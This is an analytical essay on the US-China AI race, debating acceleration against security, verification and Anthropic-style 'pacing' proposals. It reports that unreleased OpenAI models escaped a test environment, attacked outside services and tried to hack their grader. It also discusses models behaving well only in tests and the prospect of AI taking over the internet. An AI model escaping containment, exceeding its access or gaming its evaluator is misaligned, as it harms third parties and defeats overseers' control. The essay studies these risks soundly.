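# The AI Race with China: Accelerate, or Build Security and Verification First?

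## The question, the positions and the size of the lead

American companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in the world, and Chinese companies are some months behind. Few people who work on the subject in Washington or San Francisco dispute this. The disagreement is over what such a small lead implies. Some conclude that the United States should build faster and remove whatever slows American developers down. Others want to do two slower things first: secure the models, since a rival that copied them would erase the lead at once, and find ways for each government to check what the other is building.

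The debate intensified in July 2026, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model and then put it online for anyone to download. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that American AI policy was at "a crucial crossroads".

### What the argument is about

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies train one by running huge quantities of text and other data through a program that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot unveiled in October 2026, has three trillion weights, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Training and running a model both take compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. The weights are only a file, and whoever holds the file can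 run the model. Some developers choose to publish it, which makes the model open-weight. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, as the research group Epoch AI notes, while American companies keep their frontier models closed.

Much of the argument concerns AI models that do not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence would far exceed them. One possible route to them is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own more capable successors. If each generation shortens the work on the next, the side that starts first could turn a lead of months into one that nobody can close. But shortages of chips and of time for experiments could also slow the process, and the follower would then stay within reach.

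Self-improvement also adds to the worry that developers could lose control of a model, which would endanger both China and the United States, whichever had trained it. Developers shape a model's goals indirectly, by rewarding behaviour during training, and then test the result. But a model may behave well in the tests and differently elsewhere, and as human researchers do less of the work of building its successors, they have fewer chances to catch the fault. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Two prominent Chinese scientists, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi, also signed it.

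### Four positions

David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump on AI, speaks for the accelerationists. They believe China will not wait, so a rule that slows an American laboratory gives its Chinese competitors more time. They also believe the country whose models the world relies on will set the terms for everyone else. The title of the administration's July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, reflects this position.

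Safety hawks also fear China but propose a different remedy. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wants the United States to deny China advanced chips, guard its own models and use the time gained to make AI safe. Chris McGuire, a former official now at a New York think tank, argues for the chip restrictions in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). He puts China six to eight months behind and would cut its developers off from American computing power. The plan is weak because the extra time helps safety only if AI companies use it for safety work, and those companies also compete with one another.

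Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, do not want anyone to lead in superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, including its makers. They call for an international agreement, including China, to halt the work and monitor large collections of chips. Others who want an agreement first would accept less than a halt. All these proposals require verification, the means by which each side checks that the other keeps its word, that is good enough to catch a secret attempt to exceed the limits quickly.

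Others doubt the premise that China is sprinting towards AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that Americans assert this on thin evidence, and that doing so may help bring about the race they describe. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about using AI in industry, public services and daily life.

Many of the most vocal participants in this debate have a commercial interest in it. In July 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, arguing that restrictions would leave the field to China. Nvidia makes the chips on which such models run. Anthropic, which earns its money from closed models, did not sign. Amodei denies ever having sought a ban on open models,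 but tighter rules against Chinese developers would protect the company from some cheaper competitors. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that one long test run cost about $85 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At advertised prices, the same run would cost about $46 on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and $1.19 on DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A commercial interest does not refute an argument, but it is a reason to rely on estimates of the lead from people who have no models to sell.

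### How far behind China is

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, its researchers took the best Chinese model's score and calculated how long ago the best American score was last at or below that level, treating scores within one point as equal. This calendar lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag followed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. The series ends in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet surpassed OpenAI's o3, available since April.

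Epoch AI estimates that from January 2026 open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, trailed the closed frontier by four months on average, or eight points on the index. A report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, also found a four-month gap, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A gap this small is close to the limit of the index's precision. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same week of April 2026. Epoch AI's central estimates are 151.6 for Kimi K2.6 and 158.2 for GPT-5.5, but the confidence interval for the Kimi model runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the estimate for GPT-5.5.

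Ordinary users see almost no gap between the best American and Chinese models. On the Arena leaderboard, people compare answers from rival models and vote for the better one, and a formula similar to the one used for chess ratings converts their votes into scores. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the lead at 2.7% and concludes that the gap "has effectively closed". Under the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means that voters would pick the American model about 56% of the time.

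The results for hacking were very different. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3. On ExploitBench, a model must turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The most serious kind of attack lets the intruder run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models achieved it in 20 on average.

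The two institutes also tested the models on a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to see their full ability. The institutes call the results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

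McGuire interprets this test as showing a lag of about six months. That is consistent with what UK AISI found the same month for GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model. It performed like American models four months older on short hacking tasks and like one nearly seven months older on the simulated network. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months for the open-weight models of early and mid-2025.

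Estimates published in the autumn differ. On 9 October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Bloomberg Intelligence had put it at 9% for May and 6% for June, figures also given in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Two weeks after the China Daily article, Franzen reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 27 November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, warned that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on copying took effect. In the latest measurement, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, the Chinese model from October matches an Anthropic model from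 June on three new simulated networks. The institute concludes that the gap "has broadly held".

### Why the figures disagree

Some of the disagreement is about how to measure the lead. A percentage lead depends on where the scale starts, and most scores have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's Arena score would cut the American lead from 2.7% to 1.6% without changing any votes. Tests with a maximum score have a related problem, because the best models cluster just below it.

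The size of the lag also depends on when it is measured. Epoch AI's estimate grows by a day every day between Chinese releases and falls when a strong new Chinese model appears. UK AISI compares release dates, so it measures each open model's lag at release, which tends to give a lower number.

The choice of test probably affects the measured gap most. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. This is probably because developers of open models train, by accident or on purpose, on material similar to the public questions. Stanford HAI reports a similar suspicion that a high rank on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the platform. Estimates for a single model also vary with the test. CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight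 months behind the frontier on benchmarks from five fields, while UK AISI placed it five months behind on short hacking tasks.

The private tests suggest a gap of eight months or more, but they may overstate it. The analysis of 17 benchmarks itself notes that outside hosts sometimes run open models badly, and that OpenAI paid for one of the private tests and has access to most of its problems. Both faults could inflate the private figure. UK AISI's December result, which comes from new networks that leave little room for training to the test, implies a lag of only about four months. For released models at the end of 2026, four to eight months is a fair range, though hacking is the best-measured skill and much else is uncertain. All these figures are backward-looking. They differ from the catch-up time, which is how long China would need to reach today's American level if American work stopped.

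### What released models leave out

These comparisons cover only models that developers have shown to outsiders. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch AI's table. If the December version was about as good as the released one, the real lead over China was nearly four months longer than it appears when counted from the release date. UK AISI adds that Mythos 5, which Kimi K3.1 Pro matched, is not Anthropic's most capable model. Moonshot, by contrast, planned to publish the weights of K3.1 Pro twelve days after unveiling it.

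So the gap between released models may understate the American lead, and it will shrink further if American companies hold models back for safety or secrecy, even if China gains no ground. It could also overstate the lead, since Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models too. Unreleased models matter for recursive self-improvement because a company can use a model to build the next one without releasing it.

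A large lead in compute has produced only a small lead in released models. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about sixteen times as many arithmetic operations as training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later and scored five points lower on the index. For xAI's Grok 4, which scored only two points above the Kimi model, the ratio is nearer 120. Some of these estimates are speculative. Chips are also needed to run experiments, and they limit how many copies of a model can work at once, which would matter a great deal if the workers in an AI laboratory were themselves AI models.

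Adoption, the spread of AI through an economy, need not follow either of these. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued that the countries that rose during the industrial revolutions were those that spread new general-purpose technologies most widely, and that they had not always pioneered them. On that view, a lead of a few months at the frontier matters less than price and reach, where China arguably has an advantage. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of Chinese ones. But wide use also requires chips. Kimi K3 is free to download but too large for a desktop computer, and McGuire points out that almost all the cloud chips that can run it come from American firms.

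## The American policy of winning by speed

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, proposed a national project to reach AGI first. The top item in its *Recommendations* was a "Manhattan Project-like program", named after the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give their supplies a "DX rating", the top priority in American defence procurement. Suppliers must fill DX orders before all others, so the project could have obtained scarce electrical equipment and chips ahead of other buyers.

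The Trump administration adopted the goal but left most of the work to private companies. In January 2025 Trump revoked a Biden-era order that made AI developers report basic safety information to the government, and days later he told officials to change policies that might hold AI back. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released in July, deals first with cutting regulation, then with infrastructure, and finally with diplomacy and security. It opens by claiming that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards", and then draws a comparison with the space race (TIME, 2025). It also includes measures that safety hawks want, such as research into how models work inside and tighter enforcement of chip export controls.

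### The fight over state laws

Most American AI law comes from the states. In 2025, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. House Republicans tried that year to bar states from enforcing such laws for a decade. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), by law professors Arbel and Tokson, quotes a lobbyist who warned that "a fractured, state-by-state system" would slow America down in its race with China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Congress failed to pass another version in November, according to *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025), by the law firm DLA Piper.

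Trump wrote that without a single federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race". On 11 December 2025 he acted alone, signing the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order that directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so overriding state AI laws in general still requires Congress to act.

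Members of Congress have since asked for safety requirements in return for limiting state AI laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft House bill that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. One safety group thought this was far too little, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By September senators were negotiating over a draft that would also give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, as Parekh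 notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026), and a bill that only removes state rules now looks unlikely.

### What officials said in autumn 2026

In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). At an event in September, he said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*).

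That month, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted Congress to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Two days later, he said the companies "can self-regulate" and should slow down if they wanted to (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). Sacks asked why the companies needed Washington's permission, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026).

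These replies are somewhat inconsistent with the rest of the case. If slower work at American laboratories hands the lead to China, it does so whether the slowdown is voluntary or required by law. An accelerationist can answer that a company slowing down alone loses ground mainly to its American rivals, so the country keeps its lead, whereas a law slows all of them. That is probably right, but the prospect of losing ground to rivals also makes it unlikely that any company will accept the invitation to slow down.

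Bessent has been less absolute than the slogans. He also said that laboratories should answer for what they build. In a November speech, he said he expected Washington and Beijing to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September, Trump had agreed with Xi Jinping on a system of alerts about serious AI incidents, but he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

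### The argument in premises

The accelerationist case is scattered over speeches, plans and interviews. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Powerful AI will bring great military and economic power. Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, has warned that a United States behind on AI would "fall behind everywhere". The China commission's 2025 report, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), expects whoever leads in AI and quantum computing to "control the encryption of the digital economy".
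2. China will not stop. Jacob Helberg, then a member of the commission, told Reuters in 2024 that China was already racing towards AGI. Even Amodei called the possibility that China would not slow down the "toughest dilemma" for his own proposal.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than an American one. Vice President JD Vance fears that after an American pause people could find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."
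4. Restraint costs the lead. Sacks put the lead at six to nine months in June 2026 and warned that overregulation could lose it, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. Senator Ted Cruz has made the same case against "European style regulations".
5. So the United States should build as fast as it can, with few restraints.

In its strongest form, this is a serious argument. It assumes only that Chinese work continues while American work slows, so it holds even if China is neither reckless nor close to winning. It is stronger when the American lead is small, because a rule that delays work by three months matters little to a country two years ahead but uses up most of a four-month lead. Falling behind may also be harder to correct than moving too fast. A country can regulate an ordinary technology after adopting it too quickly, but it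 might never catch up on a technology that speeds up its own development.

The conclusion also depends on a fourth premise, that haste is less dangerous than falling behind. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stated it openly in an order on military AI that Arbel and Tokson quote, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks from models whose goals do not quite match their makers'. Hegseth was writing about putting AI into military systems. Commanders can test a targeting aid, withdraw it, and compare the harm from its errors with the harm from going without it. Nobody has comparable experience with an AI that its makers could not switch off, so for superintelligence the main dispute is over this premise, and many safety hawks accept the other three.

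### Is China racing to AGI?

Little evidence supported Helberg's claim. The commission's 2024 report was nearly 800 pages long, but it mentioned AGI only where it recommended an American AGI programme, and it gave no evidence of a Chinese one.

China's published AI plans are mostly industrial policy. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but its targets were economic, such as a core AI industry worth a trillion yuan (about $140 billion). The AI Plus plan of 2025 continued in that direction. On the Brookings programme *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), the China specialist Kyle Chan describes the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He argues that they take AI very seriously and want it in factories, hospitals and government offices, much as they earlier spread the internet, but that human-level AI is not their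 overriding goal. On the same programme, R. David Edelman, a former White House official, says he thinks American laboratories are chasing "the prize" and China "the application".

The United States also spends far more. Chan cites estimates that American companies will spend a trillion dollars or more on data centres and computing in 2027. Edelman suspects that the free cash flow of Nvidia, Apple, Google and Amazon exceeds what the Chinese state could put into the same work. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that China's leaders do not seem to believe in superintelligence. If they did, they would be alarmed at trailing by a year or two, but they seem content to follow closely and win on applications.

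Other evidence suggests that China may be pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has long named AGI as the company's goal, though Alexander counts him as an exception. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, told a conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and the aim was superintelligence. China's low spending is ambiguous because it cannot buy enough advanced chips. A government short of chips would talk about adoption whatever it believed about AGI, and a secret programme would not appear in its published plans. China is also trying to reproduce almost the entire global chip industry at home, which Chan believes no country has ever done. Those chips would work as well for an AGI programme as for factory robots.

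Edelman does not deny that there is a race, either. He thinks the idea of a race is "more baked into the dynamic" in China, while in the United States it serves largely to justify policies pursued for other reasons.

On balance, the evidence shows that the Chinese government wants to stay close to the United States in AI, use AI everywhere and stop depending on American chips. Some Chinese companies do aim at AGI, but the evidence does not show that the state is racing to build it. This is enough to support the modest form of the second premise, since nobody should expect those companies to stop because American ones did. We can infer little from it about whether Beijing would refuse a limit that bound both sides.

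It also changes what the US can achieve by moving fast, because a close follower's pace depends partly on the leader's. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. OpenAI had kept quiet about its methods, but Arbel and Tokson argue that competitors learned from the release itself that the approach worked and was worth their effort. If so, an American rush to AGI would also help China get there sooner.

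American policy may also have influenced Chinese intentions. Edelman asks whether chip restrictions and hostile statements gave Beijing's economic nationalists support they would otherwise have lacked, and admits that we may never know. The suspicion in the second premise is mutual. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a Chinese telecoms analyst, Ma Jihua, on the American calls for a slowdown. Ma said AI companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running".

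### What safety rules would cost

Alexander accepts the race for the sake of argument and does not want dictators to get superintelligence first. But he thinks the fourth premise is wrong about the rules safety campaigners were proposing when he wrote in 2025.

His estimate starts with compute, of which the United States has about ten times as much as China. He equates this with a lead of one to two years. He then estimates the burden of the requirements in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball. These would require the largest companies to publish their safety policies and the rules their models follow, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if so.

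Two nonprofits that run such tests, METR and Apollo Research, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year by his estimate. He allows $25 million for a large company to run its own. He guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People at AI laboratories told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring this closer to 1%. He adds another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location, which he expects to be demanded next. If each training run costs 2% more, the American advantage falls from 10 to about 9.8 (10/1.02).

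If a lead in time grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, then by his own figures the rules use up three to six days of it. That is ln(1.02)/ln(10), or about 0.9%, of one to two years.

Tests of released models suggest that the US leads by four to eight months, so a tenfold compute advantage seems to give it less time than Alexander assumes. This strengthens his argument, because at that rate a 2% loss of compute would shorten the lead by one or two days.

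Delay is a much stronger objection. Alexander converts every burden into a percentage of training cost, but extra chips can only make up for a cost, not a compulsory wait. Three months is between three-eighths and three-quarters of the measured lead, though the effect of a wait depends on what is delayed. If a company can't sell a new model for three months but can still use it to build the next one, it loses little besides revenue. If it can't use the model internally or continue training, the national lead shrinks directly. Alexander's figure for delay, the largest item in the estimate, is thinly supported because it comes from informal conversations with laboratory staff.

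The demands have also grown since Alexander wrote. A duty of care would expose developers to lawsuits of unpredictable cost, and a 1% increase in expense does not describe the effect of Washington blocking a model. Alexander concedes that he could be wrong by a factor of ten, and that ten such rules together might tip a close race. Ten rules that each added 10% to the cost of training would double it and halve the compute advantage. By his conversion, that would be a loss of about four to seven months.

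Rules on the use of AI raise a different problem. Alexander himself criticises Colorado's AI Act of 2024, under which schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions would have to assess it every year for discrimination. Large developers can absorb a fixed cost, but a small business might give up on AI altogether. This is the best argument for a single national standard, but it has little to do with whether OpenAI should test if its models can help people make biological weapons.

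Some safety rules could even lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased weights, and theft of those weights would shorten the lead by far more than a few days. Chips that reported their location would be harder to smuggle into China. A modest accident with an untested model could provoke a much harsher law than any now under discussion. Alexander finds it odd that Sacks and others who warn about safety rules also favour selling China advanced chips, since he cites an estimate that such sales could cut America's compute advantage to about twofold.

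So the fourth premise is close to false for the disclosure and testing rules of 2025, but true for a mandatory halt of several months that applies only to American companies. The Senate draft falls between the two, and its effect would depend mostly on how often the government used its power to block a model and how quickly it decided.

### Adoption or the best model

Jeffrey Ding argues that power comes from spreading a technology widely, which challenges the first premise, or at least the assumption that powerful AI has to mean the most powerful model. Klaassen and McDonald (2026) apply his argument to China in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, published by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. They argue that a model close to the frontier is good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and finance if people use it widely. China has more industrial robots at work than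 the rest of the world combined, and 18 fully automated port terminals with another 27 under construction. In a 2025 survey, 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, against 32% in the United States. Klaassen and McDonald conclude that safety rules would help America compete, because people who distrust AI will resist using it.

Their evidence is uneven. Robots and automated ports show that China is good at automating industry, which is unsurprising in a country with about 105 million manufacturing workers against America's 13 million, but not that Chinese offices or laboratories get more out of language models. People who say in a survey that they trust AI do not necessarily use it, and they may answer such questions cautiously in an authoritarian state. A country can also adopt models it did not build. Edelman says American companies privately admit to running Chinese open models, uneasily,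 because they cost about 5% as much as American ones. America could gain from AI that way even if its own frontier companies lost the business.

Accelerationists can answer that they want adoption too. Ford (2025) lists mass adoption alongside cutting red tape among the aims of the Action Plan's first part, and a patchwork of state rules on using AI would hinder adoption. Accelerationists can also argue that in some fields the best model matters even if few people have it. Chan, who rejects the idea of a single race, still thinks it would be bad for the United States if China were first to have a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos and could try it on American defences.

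Their most important reply is that Ding's history may be a poor guide to superintelligence, which, unlike steam engines and electric motors, could design better versions of itself. Alexander, although he favours safety rules, argues that China's advantage in robots and drones would look less impressive if American models became superintelligent while Chinese ones were still approaching that level. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the gap would last. They expect self-improvement to bring diminishing returns, so the follower would catch up once its own models started improving themselves.

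This reply creates a second problem for accelerationists. If AI remains an ordinary technology, however useful, Ding is probably right and the reply fails. If AI becomes superintelligent, a lead of a few months could matter enormously, but so could a failure to control it, which makes Hegseth's willingness to accept imperfect alignment much harder to defend. The Trump administration now prefers the word "superintelligence" for AI in general, so it can hardly treat superintelligent AI as a remote possibility.

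## Proposals to slow down without losing the lead

Anthropic believes that a lead over China could matter enormously and that developers could lose control of the AI systems they build. In May 2026, it mainly wanted the lead to grow. By September, its chief executive, Amodei, was proposing that American companies use up some of that lead by slowing down.

### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects AI to be transforming economies and armies. In the first, Washington has tightened its chip controls and disrupted Chinese companies' use of distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. The United States and its allies could then be 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, Washington has left the loopholes open, and Chinese companies have used American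 chips to catch up or take the lead.

Much of the argument concerns who gets a dangerous ability first. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which went to selected partners in April, can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack. With its help, Mozilla fixed more security bugs in Firefox in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. Anthropic also fears that AI could do the surveillance and policing that authoritarian governments now need large numbers of people to do.

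Anthropic thinks a long lead would help safety too. It argues that if American and Chinese labs were equally advanced, companies would feel pressure to skip tests before a release, and governments would hesitate to regulate. This is persuasive, since American officials already cite competition with China when they oppose restrictions. Anthropic also expects talks with China on AI safety to go best "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". That is less certain, because a government that is far behind has little reason to accept limits that could keep it there.

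### The employees' letter

By Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's count, about 1,337 employees of the leading Western AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Some were chief scientists or founders. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

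The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined three claims in the letter. It found evidence for the first, that AI companies are close to fully automating their own research. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, while a simple forecast by METR has AI doing over 99% of research tasks by 2032. It is less clear that partial automation has sped up progress. Epoch AI saw no acceleration in its index as of August, but in November it reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten the earlier trend.

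The second claim, that automated research would be dangerous, is based more on reasoning than on measurement. Models might become useful for cyber or biological attacks before anyone had prepared a defence, or improve faster than their developers' ability to control them. A company whose internal models were far better than any publicly available model would also hold a great deal of power. IFP could not rule out any of these risks and thinks this justifies preparing now.

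The third claim is that pacing is the right response. IFP considers "pacing" too vague to judge and proposes a conditional version. Experts would set thresholds in advance for which kinds of automated research were too risky. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety work, or to spreading existing AI more widely. Capabilities might still grow much faster than they do today.

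An accelerationist could accept most of this, because it requires little sacrifice unless the danger appears. IFP also wants tighter chip controls to lengthen the lead, and at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the government's testing centre. But nobody has set the thresholds yet, and if research speeds up as suddenly as the signatories fear, there may be little time to act once a company crosses one.

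### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for an immediate slowdown. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

Two things had changed Amodei's mind. AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because models were doing more to build their successors. And in July, a group of unreleased OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and, without being asked to, attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They also tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that in six to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

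Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for a slowdown on the same weekend as Amodei, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in this order.

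1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. They would need help from governments, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
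3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

Amodei compared the evaluators with bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas METR cannot fine Anthropic.

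Amodei had already asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, outlines a federal law that would require them, along with risk assessments and outside testing. The law would also let the government block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Such a law would largely meet Karpf's objection, but Congress has not passed one.

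The November outline would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). A company that built a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could extend the wait. The company could presumably still sell the model in the meantime. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

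### No slower than the lead allows

The plan's central rule, from Amodei's September essay, is that any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the CCP (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). Amodei argues that if American companies slowed down by more than this, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. Those projects would then run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and if nothing went wrong, China would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

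Under this rule, if China does not slow down, a six-month lead allows six months of delay in total, however many models American companies build. Months used now will not be available later, when the models will be more dangerous. A country that used its whole lead would end up in the neck-and-neck race that Anthropic warned about in May.

The lead is also too short for the slowdown Amodei wants. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The measured lead in released models is four to eight months, so even one extra year would require a lead one and a half to three times as long. This is probably why he combines pacing with chip controls, action against distillation and better security at AI companies. The year or two he hopes for matches the 12 to 24 months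 in Anthropic's May paper, a lead the United States does not yet have.

Someone would also have to measure the lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what the leader is ahead in, and argues that a gap matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. Measuring the lead is a practical problem for the rule because estimates already differ by several months, which is all the time available for slowing down.

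Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but he worries about how Beijing would see a much longer American lead. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Anthropic's paper quotes a Chinese security analyst who reacted to Mythos Preview by complaining that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a fully automatic Gatling gun. One analyst's alarm is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do, but it does suggest that a two-year lead would frighten people whose cooperation Amodei needs for his third step.

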